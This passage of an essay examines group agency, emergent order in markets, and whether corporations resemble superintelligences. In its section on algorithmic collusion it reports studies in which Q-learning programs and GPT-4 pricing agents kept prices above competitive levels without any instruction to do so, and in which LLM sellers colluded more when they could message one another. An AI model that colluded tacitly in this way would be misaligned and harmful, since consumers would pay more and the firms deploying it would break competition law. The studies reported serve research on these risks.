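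Pettit describes a procedure closer to how committees work. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against earlier votes. If they find a contradiction, they discuss which vote to reverse. The three directors might change the board's view of demand, of borrowing or of the factory, and their original votes do not determine which. Pettit therefore says that such a group constructs its view from its members' votes and does not simply take it from them.

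### From consistency to a group mind

List and Pettit's case that some organisations are agents builds on these results. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An organisation that pursues goals over time has to judge questions that bear on each other.
2. It cannot act reliably on its judgments unless they are more or less consistent.
3. No rule that meets the theorem's conditions guarantees consistency, so the organisation must sometimes adopt judgments that most of its members reject.
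4. Knowing what the members think about a question is therefore not enough to tell us what the organisation's judgment on it will be.
5. To explain what the organisation does, we have to attribute beliefs and goals to the organisation itself.
6. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.

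Together, these steps give us a provisional reason to believe that some organisations really are agents.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) defends the early steps by arguing that any group with declared purposes will face the dilemma and must resolve it by reasoning as a group. However, a group never has to choose whether to overrule a majority if its members agree closely enough or if it hands its decisions to one person, so the argument applies only to organisations where neither is the case.

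The move from step 4 to step 5 is the most doubtful. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit hold that a group's judgments depend on its members' judgments taken as whole sets, not statement by statement. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this does not support their conclusion. Even if a group believes what few of its members believe, and its view on one question depends on their views on others, its view may still be easy to predict from facts about the members. In the factory example, anyone who knows the three directors' opinions and the premise-based rule can easily work out that the board will build. The board's judgment is weakly emergent at most, and no simulation is needed to find it.

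To support the last step, List compares group agency to gravity and electromagnetism, which we accept as real because physicists can't explain certain phenomena without them. Economists model firms as agents that maximise profit, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. But a model can be useful without being indispensable. Moen (2023) notes in *Groups as fictional agents* that scholars who model states this way usually don't think a country is literally an agent.

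### Do groups add anything to their members?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton called talk of group minds "plainly metaphorical". He argued that when people say the working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that most workers are. List replies that Quinton may be right about a whole class of people but not about organised bodies such as companies. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects Quinton's view. He also rejects the claims that a group's agency really belongs to the individuals who act for it and that society can be explained without group agents.

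Kirk Ludwig, another philosopher, developed in more detail the individualist position that individuals are the only agents. On his analysis, "the board closed the factory" means that several people each contributed to the closure, some of them through roles that others accept, and not that a further agent called the board closed it. People can do something together in this sense without any plan, as when a crowd tramples a flower bed.

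List answers such reductions with an analogy. A person's actions depend entirely on muscles and brain regions, but we don't conclude that the muscles are the agents. Even if another agent took over the work of one brain region, the actions would still be the person's. This shows that an agent can consist of parts, perhaps even of other agents, but not that any particular company is an agent, because employees, unlike muscles, have their own reasons, which may already explain what the company does.

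Moen accepts the impossibility theorem but argues that individuals still control the outcome, because they choose which statements to vote on and can vote insincerely. If the board uses a premise-based procedure and Ben wants to stop the factory, he can vote against P even though he believes it. P then loses by two votes to one, and the board rejects the factory.

The board now officially holds that demand will not grow, although Ann and Ben both think it will. If they are right, the board has a false belief that it would have avoided if its members had given their honest opinions. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, argues that we could not have predicted this by treating the board as a rational agent that tries to form true beliefs, because we would also have needed to know what Ben wants.

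This objection is strongest for a small board, where an observer can find out what each member wants. It is weaker for an organisation with 50,000 employees, where nobody could collect that information and many policies outlast the people who voted for them. Moen can reply that treating such an organisation as an agent is a useful fiction. But some people think a system has goals if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and that reply concedes most of what they claim about organisations. List regards success in interpreting a group as an agent as good evidence that it is one, but he also requires the group to actually have the states that his conditions describe. In a company, an investigator could look for these states in accounts, targets and the procedures that link them to action.

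### Spokesmen, factions and markets

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a crowd becomes a single person when its members authorise someone to speak for them. Pettit accepts much of this. When an authorised spokesman states a goal or belief for the group, the statement makes it the group's rather than reporting what the group already thinks, because the members have agreed to act accordingly. But if one individual makes all the decisions, the only agent may be that individual, with many helpers.

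Hobbes thought that a group could speak through a single spokesman or through a majority of its members. Pettit replies that a majority can contradict itself, a problem known as the discursive dilemma, so the members must construct a consistent view that may differ from anyone's. This reply works against majorities but not against a single spokesman, so a company whose founder settles every important question may have no mind apart from the founder's.

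Another objection is that real organisations are divided. One ministry may subsidise tobacco farmers while another pays for campaigns against smoking. List replies that conflict among members does not count against group agency as long as we still need to treat the whole as an agent to explain what it does. Perfect consistency would be too strict a standard, since people are inconsistent too. A better standard is whether the organisation tends to correct contradictions when someone points them out. A cabinet that makes the two ministries agree on a policy acts more like an agent than one that lets both continue for decades. By this standard, the same government can be an agent in foreign policy but barely one in tobacco policy.

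Pettit does not extend group agency to markets. According to Moen, Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants can be merely metaphorical. Traders who sell a government's bonds may force it to cut spending, but the market has no procedure for reviewing their opinions and settling on a joint view.

Unlike a market, a company can make commitments. Nobody can promise a government, for example, that the bond market will lend to it at 4 per cent next year. Pettit argues that a company that states an intention cannot later claim, as a person could, to have misread its own mind, because its authorised statement is what gave it the intention. A company can also promise not to change its mind, and it has a reason to keep that promise because it wants a reputation for keeping its word.

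### Can a group agent arise unintended?

According to Pettit, ant colonies and bee swarms can be group agents without any member's understanding or consent, because their members follow largely automatic routines. He assumes that human group agents cannot form this way. People regard what they do for a group as their own action, for which others can hold them responsible, so a human group can be an agent only if its members knowingly go along with it.

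Pettit's condition is weaker than it sounds. An employee who takes a job to avoid starvation does not join voluntarily in the ordinary sense, and may understand the company's procedures badly, but still knows that the work contributes to what the company does. The condition therefore rules out a human group agent whose members do not know that they are contributing to a group, but it does not require anyone to have planned the group.

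*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. In Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. But it is hard to see how they could take that step as a group unless they were already an agent. One possible answer is that they take it individually and gradually. A club might start by voting on whatever comes up. After an embarrassing contradiction, one member begins to compare each proposal with old minutes, others copy the habit, and eventually members expect every decision to fit the earlier ones. Each person intends only to avoid further embarrassment, but the club now has the procedure Pettit describes.

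Even a carefully designed organisation can form views that nobody intended. The judges who found the defendant liable knew how their court worked, and none of them wanted that verdict. The same could happen on a larger scale in a company if separate departments settled the premises and another department had to act on the conclusion. The theorem does not show that an organisation can develop a lasting goal that nobody wants, because it concerns judgments at a particular time, and the unwanted ones may not consistently favour the same outcome.

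### Group consciousness

An organisation could meet all the conditions for agency without feeling anything. In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a billion people, roughly the population of China, who each do the job of one neuron. They communicate by radio and together control an artificial body for an hour. Functionalism holds that a mental state depends only on the role it plays in a system, so it seems to imply that the group could have experiences. Block found that hard to believe and used the example as an objection to functionalism.

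In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel sees no good reason for a materialist to deny that the country is conscious merely because its parts are people. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and would probably say the same of intelligent aliens whose brains were spread across several separate bodies. The United States also has a vast number of parts that exchange information, and it monitors itself and responds to threats. Because Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional on materialism, a reader who finds it absurd can treat it as a reason to doubt materialism or current theories of consciousness.

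List argued tentatively against group consciousness in "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?" (2018). The argument relies on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The neurons in a brain are densely connected, whereas colleagues exchange very little information compared with what each of their brains processes. An organisation would therefore integrate far too little information to be conscious in the way that a person is. The theory is highly controversial, so the argument gives only a reason to doubt that groups are conscious.

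### Companies and machines as agents

In his 2021 comparison of group agency and artificial intelligence, List suggests that a group agent can be seen as a kind of AI system with social instead of electronic hardware. Group agents and AI systems both combine information from several sources and revise their representations in response to their surroundings. Both can also cause harm for which no individual seems fully responsible.

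List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap, and that treating AI systems as responsible might eventually close similar gaps.

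For List, responsibility requires agency, the ability to make moral judgments and act on them, access to the relevant information, and control over the choice. He suggests that powerful organisations should have to show they meet these conditions before they receive a licence to operate. For AI systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own, he proposes that regulators require either a similar moral capacity or an arrangement under which someone else accepts liability.

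Companies and AI systems depend on people in different ways. What a company does at any moment depends on what its members do, and List uses the impossibility results to argue that its attitudes are still not just theirs. This argument is unnecessary for an AI system, because its designers and operators influence its behaviour without being parts of it. Once running, it may need little or no human involvement. Pettit's requirement of knowing participation concerns human members, so it does not rule out a group of AI systems becoming an agent unnoticed. List observed in 2021 that researchers working on multi-agent systems had mostly studied how the agents interact, and had focused less on whether the whole system could become an agent.

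## Whether markets and competition have goals

Unlike a company, a market has no procedure for deciding as a whole. Yet markets produce results so orderly that people talk about what "the market" wants, even though nobody gives orders that could explain those results. Markets are therefore a good place to check whether goals can arise unintended from interaction.

### Knowledge that no participant holds

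Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use facts when no single person knows all of them. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are for sale this week. A central planner would have to rely on statistics, which lump such cases together and lose the details that matter.

Hayek's answer was the price system. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone discovers a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it and buy substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so other people economise on those. Hardly anyone needs to know why tin became scarcer. They act on the price, a coarse-grained variable that gives them one number in place of thousands of facts.

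Hayek held that the market's result resembles what one mind with all the information might have chosen, though he conceded that the adjustment is never perfect. If so, a market can do better than its best-informed member. But the problem it solves is narrow, because prices depend on what people can pay. A hungry person without money has no effect on the price of grain.

Laboratory experiments support part of the argument. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that in 1948 Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle. Prices varied widely, and the traders missed much of the possible gain. In 1962 Vernon Smith instead used a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers publicly announce bids and asking prices whenever they like and trade when a bid meets an asking price. Prices soon approached the level at which supply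 equals demand, even though each trader knew only their own costs or values.

### Traders who bid at random

To test how much of this success depends on the traders' intelligence, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that made random offers. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes a market with six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and the item's value to the buyer. Each seller's program asked for a random amount between the item's cost to the seller and 200 dollars. The programs had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise anything.

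Efficiency here means the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. The random programs achieved about 99 per cent, as did human students in the same market. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives a small example that helps show why random offers can work. Five buyers and five sellers each want to trade one item.

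| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost to the seller | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Gain if they trade | 9 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −7 |

The total gain is largest, at 15, when the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers. If all five items change hands, the total is 5, whoever trades with whom, because prices only move money between buyers and sellers.

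A ban on losses does not prevent this. The buyer who values the item at 10 could buy from the seller whose cost is 9, the next buyer from the seller whose cost is 7, and so on, for five trades that each gain 1. The auction makes that unlikely because the highest bid takes priority. A random bid between 0 and 10 beats a random bid between 0 and 2 nine times in ten, so the buyers who value the item most tend to trade first. Repeated offers also help. Sunder calculates that the expected efficiency of random trading would be only 50 per cent if the auction ended after one round, but at least 81 per cent with further rounds.

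Gode and Sunder also ran the programs without the limit, which allowed them to trade at a loss. Prices then fluctuated with no tendency to settle. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reports efficiencies of 90.0, 90.0, 76.7, 48.8 and 86.0 per cent in five such markets. Most of these figures are fairly high because the profitable trades can outweigh the unprofitable ones even when nearly everything is sold.

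Gode and Sunder regarded the limit as part of the market's discipline, since traders must be able to settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat object that a real budget only stops buyers from spending money they don't have. Market organisers don't know what an item is worth to each buyer, so they cannot stop anyone from overpaying. The limit therefore describes the traders' own good sense in refusing a loss. Tubaro likewise concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence.

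The random programs also did less well on prices than on efficiency. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random programs and 1.70 with people. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price can be far from the predicted price when supply and demand are asymmetric. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), Gode and Sunder themselves noted that the random programs did worse than people on a measure of how profits are distributed among the traders.

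LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, found that the result also depended on a rule that others had overlooked. After every trade, the auction cancelled all outstanding offers, so the programs drew new random ones. In simulations with 200 traders, average efficiency was 91 per cent with this rule and 50 per cent without it, when each trader could make only one offer. Milder versions of the rule worked about as well.

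These objections show that the auction alone does not explain the result, and that small changes to its rules matter a great deal. Even so, the programs together came close to the best possible allocation, though none had any information about the others or compared one trade with another. This ability is weakly emergent but not wholly unplanned, because people wrote the auction's rules. Nothing in the auction represents the total gain, so maximising it is at most an as-if goal.

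### Selection without calculation

In 1962, Gary Becker had used random choice to make a similar point about shoppers. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) summarises the result: if people choose at random from what they can afford, they still buy less of a good on average when its price rises. Suppose shoppers split €10 at random between apples and pears that cost €1 each. They buy five apples on average. If apples go up to €2, the shoppers still ignore the price, but they can now afford at most five apples, so the average falls to 2.5.

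Fresh Economic Thinking's *Gary Becker knew rationality was not required* quotes Becker's conclusion that demand falling as prices rise is as good evidence that households behave "as if" they were irrational as that they behave "as if" they were rational. Experimenters therefore need a stricter test, and *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not really done without rationality, because his argument takes the prices shoppers face as given.

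For firms, the corresponding mechanism is survival. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, traffic shifts there, though no driver has changed route.

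The same thing can happen in an industry. Suppose every bakery sells €100 of bread a day. Half of them employ four workers and spend €30 a day on machines, while the rest employ two workers and spend €56. At a daily wage of €15, their costs are €90 and €86, so both kinds survive. At a wage of €20, their costs are €110 and €96, and the first kind goes out of business. The average bakery now has two workers instead of three. The industry has replaced labour with machines, as a textbook profit maximiser would, although no bakery changed its methods in response to the wage. By Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, the population of bakeries adapted but no individual bakery did, just as a population of bacteria can evolve to avoid a poison.

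Alchian set limits on this argument. A firm needs a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and it has to beat only its actual rivals, so it can succeed while performing poorly if they do worse. Firms also copy successful competitors and improve by trial and error, but this can leave them stuck where no small change helps, even if a larger one would. Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, purely by luck.

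### Outcomes that nobody wants

Selection for profit does not make an industry as a whole more profitable. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including the one that produced it, $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste but costs $300 a month to run. A farm therefore earns $1,000, minus $1 for every farm without a filter, minus $300 if it runs one itself.

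| Other farms without filters | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 500 | $200 | $499 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, an owner earns $299 more by switching the filter off. If all of them do so, each earns nothing instead of the $700 they would have earned by keeping the filters on. Selection makes matters worse, because an owner who keeps filtering on principle loses money and eventually has to sell.

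Alexander named such situations after Moloch, the child-devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He argues that when people compete for one thing, whoever sacrifices some other value to get more of it gains an advantage, and the rest must do the same or fail. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay, including auctions in which bidders wildly overpay and rats that breed until only the most ruthless competitors survive.

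Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that people who were only 95 per cent selfish would do much better. But a little kindness isn't enough on this lake, because switching off a filter gains the owner $299 and costs the other farms $999 in total. To keep it running, an owner would have to value a dollar of someone else's profit at about 30 cents. Rules are a more promising remedy. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared resources successfully. In Alanya, Turkey, for instance, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and took turns at the best ones.

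### Does "the system wants this" add anything?

Dirty water does not appear to be a goal of the lake or of competition itself. If it were, we would expect the lake to stay dirty in new ways when circumstances changed. But if the cost of running a filter fell to 50 cents, every owner would run one to save the $1 of damage from their own waste, and nothing would act to keep the lake dirty.

We can also use the payoffs to predict when the trap will appear, which we could not do if we knew only that "the system wants pollution." Suppose that fewer, larger farms produced the same total waste. With three farms, each farm's own waste would cost it about $333 a month, so a selfish owner would pay $300 for a filter. With four, it would cost each farm $250, so the owner would not buy one.

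The phrase is more useful when nobody knows the payoffs. If a government requires filters, the owners may save money by buying cheaper feed that pollutes the water in another way. An official who thinks of the industry as trying to cut costs will expect this and watch for it. That prediction is valuable, but the persistent cost-cutting comes from the owners, each of whom wants a profit. Their choices steadily produce an outcome that none of them wants, but the industry as a whole is not pursuing that outcome.

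### A market is not one rational person

Economists have often modelled a whole economy as one rational consumer. This could give a market preferences of its own, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Suppose Dora works in an orchard and spends all her money on apples, while Emil works in a bakery and spends all his on bread. Their wages rise and fall with the prices of what they produce.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
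|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | €1 | €2 |
| Price of a loaf | €2 | €1 |
| Dora earns and buys | €2, 2 apples | €10, 5 apples |
| Emil earns and buys | €10, 5 loaves | €2, 2 loaves |
| Together they buy | 2 apples, 5 loaves | 5 apples, 2 loaves |

Dora and Emil each choose consistently, and together they spend €12 a week. In each of two weeks, they bought one basket when the other week's basket would have cost them €9. A single shopper with stable tastes would not do this. Some utility function fits any behaviour, as the trivial cases show, but no utility function that ranks baskets in the same order at all prices fits their combined purchases.

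Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result in the early 1970s. It concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount available. If everyone in an economy is rational in the standard sense, excess demand has three properties:

- It changes continuously as prices change.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price has no effect.
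- Its total value is zero, because people's spending matches their income.

The theorem shows that individual rationality guarantees almost nothing about excess demand beyond these properties. For any pattern of excess demand that has them, some economy of rational people, with at least as many people as goods, will produce it at all prices not close to zero. Such an economy may have several equilibria, and its prices may circle forever without reaching any of them.

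In "Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?" (1992), Alan Kirman argued that a model with one representative consumer may wrongly predict how an economy will respond to a new policy, even if it fits past data. He also described cases in which a single rational consumer makes the same choices as the whole group but prefers one situation to another when every member of the group prefers the opposite. We cannot infer what is good for the members from such a consumer's preferences, and it would be strange to call those preferences the group's goals.

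These results show that a market made up of rational people need not behave rationally as a whole. Some markets could still behave like one person. If rich and poor people would all spend an extra euro in the same way, total demand doesn't depend on who receives it and is what a single consumer would choose. Real tastes and incomes may also cause fewer inconsistencies than the theorem allows. And inconsistent choices would not by themselves prove that a market isn't an agent, since people make them too.

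Tubaro observes that the theorem and the random-trader experiments together suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for collective order. Rational people may produce erratic demand, and programs that trade at random can allocate goods almost perfectly under good rules. A market's efficiency is therefore not evidence that it has a collective mind with preferences.

### High prices without an agreement

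Sellers face a trap of their own. Two rivals would both earn more at high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Buyers benefit from this, and competition law in most countries forbids sellers to agree to keep prices high. Pricing programs can sometimes keep prices high without any agreement.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020). They simulated two firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices that both had charged in the previous period. For each of these 225 situations it kept an estimate of how much every price would earn in the long run, and updated it by the rule

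new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the next situation),

where *α* is the speed of learning and *δ*, here 0.95, is the weight on the future. At first the programs often tried prices at random, and they did so less and less over time. They could not communicate, and nothing in their instructions mentioned cooperation.

In the main version, an item cost 1 to produce. Two competing firms would charge about 1.47, and a monopoly owning both would charge about 1.92. The programs settled on prices in between and typically captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make. The share was 85 per cent in a representative case with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

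High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to cooperate. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until one reached $23.7 million, a result that nobody intended or profited from.

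Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what kept prices high. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The brief price war usually made the original cut unprofitable, which is how a human cartel deters cheating. The retaliation also suggests that the two programs had not become one agent, because a single owner of both firms would have no reason to punish one of them for a low price and would just raise it again.

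One objection is that the programs learn slowly. In the representative case they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Partly for this reason, Arnoud den Boer and colleagues argued in "Artificial Collusion" (2022) that such results are little guide to real markets. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals might differ from the real ones. Prices also depend on the program's design. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were far lower when programs also learned from what they would have earned at prices they had not tried.

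Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station altered its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. In their 2020 working paper, adoption raised profit margins by about 9 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did, starting about a year later.

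Better demand forecasting alone would not easily explain this pattern, because it would also benefit stations without competitors. The delay is also consistent with the programs needing time to learn. But Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and could not see how it worked. Stations also choose whether to adopt, and may do so because they expect margins to change. The researchers tried to correct for this by using adoption across a station's brand, which is less likely to reflect local conditions.

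Language models need no such training period. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's. Every round, each model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, the models were charging well above the competitive price.

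Seemingly harmless wording in the instructions affected how high prices went. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The models' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and further tests indicated that this concern helped keep prices up.

GPT-4's training data presumably included a great deal about price wars and cartels, so the experiment does not show that cooperation arose from interaction alone. The competitors were also copies of one model, with the same habits. In "Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions" (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues used language models as sellers in the kind of auction studied by Smith and by Gode and Sunder. The tendency to collude varied by model and was stronger when the sellers could message each other.

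## Whether corporations, states and markets are a kind of superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds humans at almost everything. Several writers have argued that companies, governments and markets are already something like this. If they are right, the past few centuries show how people fare alongside such systems and how well laws can restrain them.

### Slow AIs, artificial agents and social technologies

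The science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a December 2017 talk. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, even if that harms people. A carmaker and a brewery have different official goals, but both must pursue revenue to avoid bankruptcy. Employees come and go like cells in a body, and a company can replace even a chief executive who harms it.

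Stross also described two ways laws fail to restrain companies. In regulatory capture, an industry gains influence over the agency that oversees it, often because the only people who understand the industry have worked in it. In regulatory lag, the rules arrive too late. By 2011, when European websites began to warn visitors about cookies (small files that can track them), companies already had other ways to track people.

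The political theorist David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people built to be more powerful than themselves. Their modern forms work almost regardless of the people and places involved, so countries as different as Denmark and South Korea could both prosper with them. Runciman calls the resulting transformation of human life the First Singularity, by analogy with the one some people expect from AI. But he credits the state with what he calls superagency, not superintelligence. Following Hobbes, he holds that a state is no cleverer than its people but can act on a larger scale, so a government of fools can still fight a war.

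Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, make a similar comparison but draw a different conclusion. They describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies, which condense what many people know into a form that others can use. Prices, election results and GDP figures all do this, but they leave information out. For example, before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where problems were growing.

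A large language model similarly condenses a huge body of human writing. Someone who asks one for help with a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues conclude that these models are not agents, and that people see them, like markets and states, as agents because stories about characters are easier to grasp. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up, adds that the older systems have no intentions either.

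This description fits an AI agent less well than it fits a model that only produces text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them without human help. Such a system acts towards a goal over many steps, even if it learned everything it knows from human writing.

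### The argument in steps

The argument that institutions are already superintelligent, which *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* sets out in a shorter form, runs as follows:

1. Institutions can do intellectual work that no individual can.
2. They pursue goals, such as profit or national power.
3. Those goals conflict with human interests.
4. Institutions resist people's attempts to correct them.
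5. Anything that fits this description is a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want.

Institutions do some work that no individual could. Whether they have goals depends on the institution, since many companies have procedures for reaching a consistent view and markets do not. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Stross credits companies with several aims at once, including whatever the person in charge wants, which makes them sound less single-minded.

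The conflict with human interests is only partial. A company usually earns revenue by selling people something they want, although some of those products, such as cigarettes, harm them. Companies' resistance to correction is also limited. Seat belts were not standard in cars in the 1950s, and Stross himself credits regulation with making cars safer.

In a review of Runciman's book, the Irish minister Paschal Donohoe (2023) objected that states and corporations do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. But people depend on their cells and are still agents, so this dependence doesn't settle whether an institution is an agent. The dependence does make institutions easier to correct, because shareholders can dismiss a board and voters can dismiss a government.

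Institutions could have goals, conflict with human interests and resist correction without being superintelligent. A pocket calculator does arithmetic that no individual can match, and nobody calls it a superintelligence. The argument works only if institutions outperform people at nearly everything, or at least at the things that would make a superintelligence dangerous.

### Speed, numbers and quality

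In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one in many fields. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, much as people think better than chimpanzees. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* places corporations closest to the collective kind, but notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than today's groups. Genewein and colleagues also describe a superintelligence as more capable than large human organisations, so a large company would not qualify.

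Because a definition can't show how dangerous companies are, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares them with a superintelligence trait by trait in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A company thinks no faster than its members, because ten people cannot finish one train of thought ten times faster. It cannot redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to improve its own thinking tend to produce bureaucracy. Its managers have their own lives and fears, so they don't always work toward the same goal. It also faces rival companies, governments and a critical public, all made up of people as clever as its own.

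Yudkowsky also asks whether companies are instrumentally efficient, meaning that no human can find a better way to reach their goals than the one they choose. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* illustrates this with a chess program that is far stronger than its opponent. If the program makes a move that looks bad, the opponent should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Few people would conclude the same about a company's apparent mistakes. Outsiders often notice when a company does something foolish, and its share price may fall.

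Companies can do harm despite these differences, and Yudkowsky accepts that some, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths. But he argues that they are poor evidence about superintelligence. We can't conclude from their record that a superintelligence would be manageable, or from the possible dangers of superintelligence that companies are the real threat.

### A processor, a chess game and a budget

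A chip company can design a processor that none of its employees could design alone. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor announced in 2022, contains 80 billion transistors. An engineer who placed one every second without sleeping would need more than 2,500 years. Chip companies divide the design into blocks and fix in advance how the blocks connect, so each team can work without knowing the details of the others. Software does most of the layout, but large organisations also built that software.

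A company that can do this may still make mistakes that an individual can see. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, because a table inside it lacked a few entries. Intel already knew about the flaw, but at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. Customers were furious, and within two months Intel offered a new chip to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. The company was far from efficient by Yudkowsky's standard, since many of its customers could have suggested a better plan.

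Chess is harder to divide into blocks. In 1999 world champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against a crowd that chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day for each move and advice from four young players. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised much of the analysis the crowd posted. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. The crowd probably played far better than most of its members could have alone, but it still lost to the best individual player.

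Yudkowsky makes the same point about Go. In 2010, the staff of a company the size of Microsoft could not have helped its strongest player enough to beat the world champion. Six years later, however, Google's AI company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by building AlphaGo, although none of the developers could have beaten him themselves. An organisation that is weak at a task when it has only minutes may be very strong at it when it has years, because its members can divide up the work of building a tool.

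Governments can fail at tasks that require neither brilliance nor a large workforce. Almost every member of the US Congress agrees that the government needs a budget by 1 October each year. Yet Congress passed all its regular spending bills on time for only four of the fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, and in autumn 2025 much of the government shut down for 43 days.

Suppose two parties each value their own budget at 10, the other's at 6 and no budget at 0. A party that holds out until the other gives way gets 10 instead of 6, but if both hold out, both get 0. This can happen even when all the members understand the risk, so the failure need not come from a lack of intelligence among them.

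### What would change if AIs replaced the people

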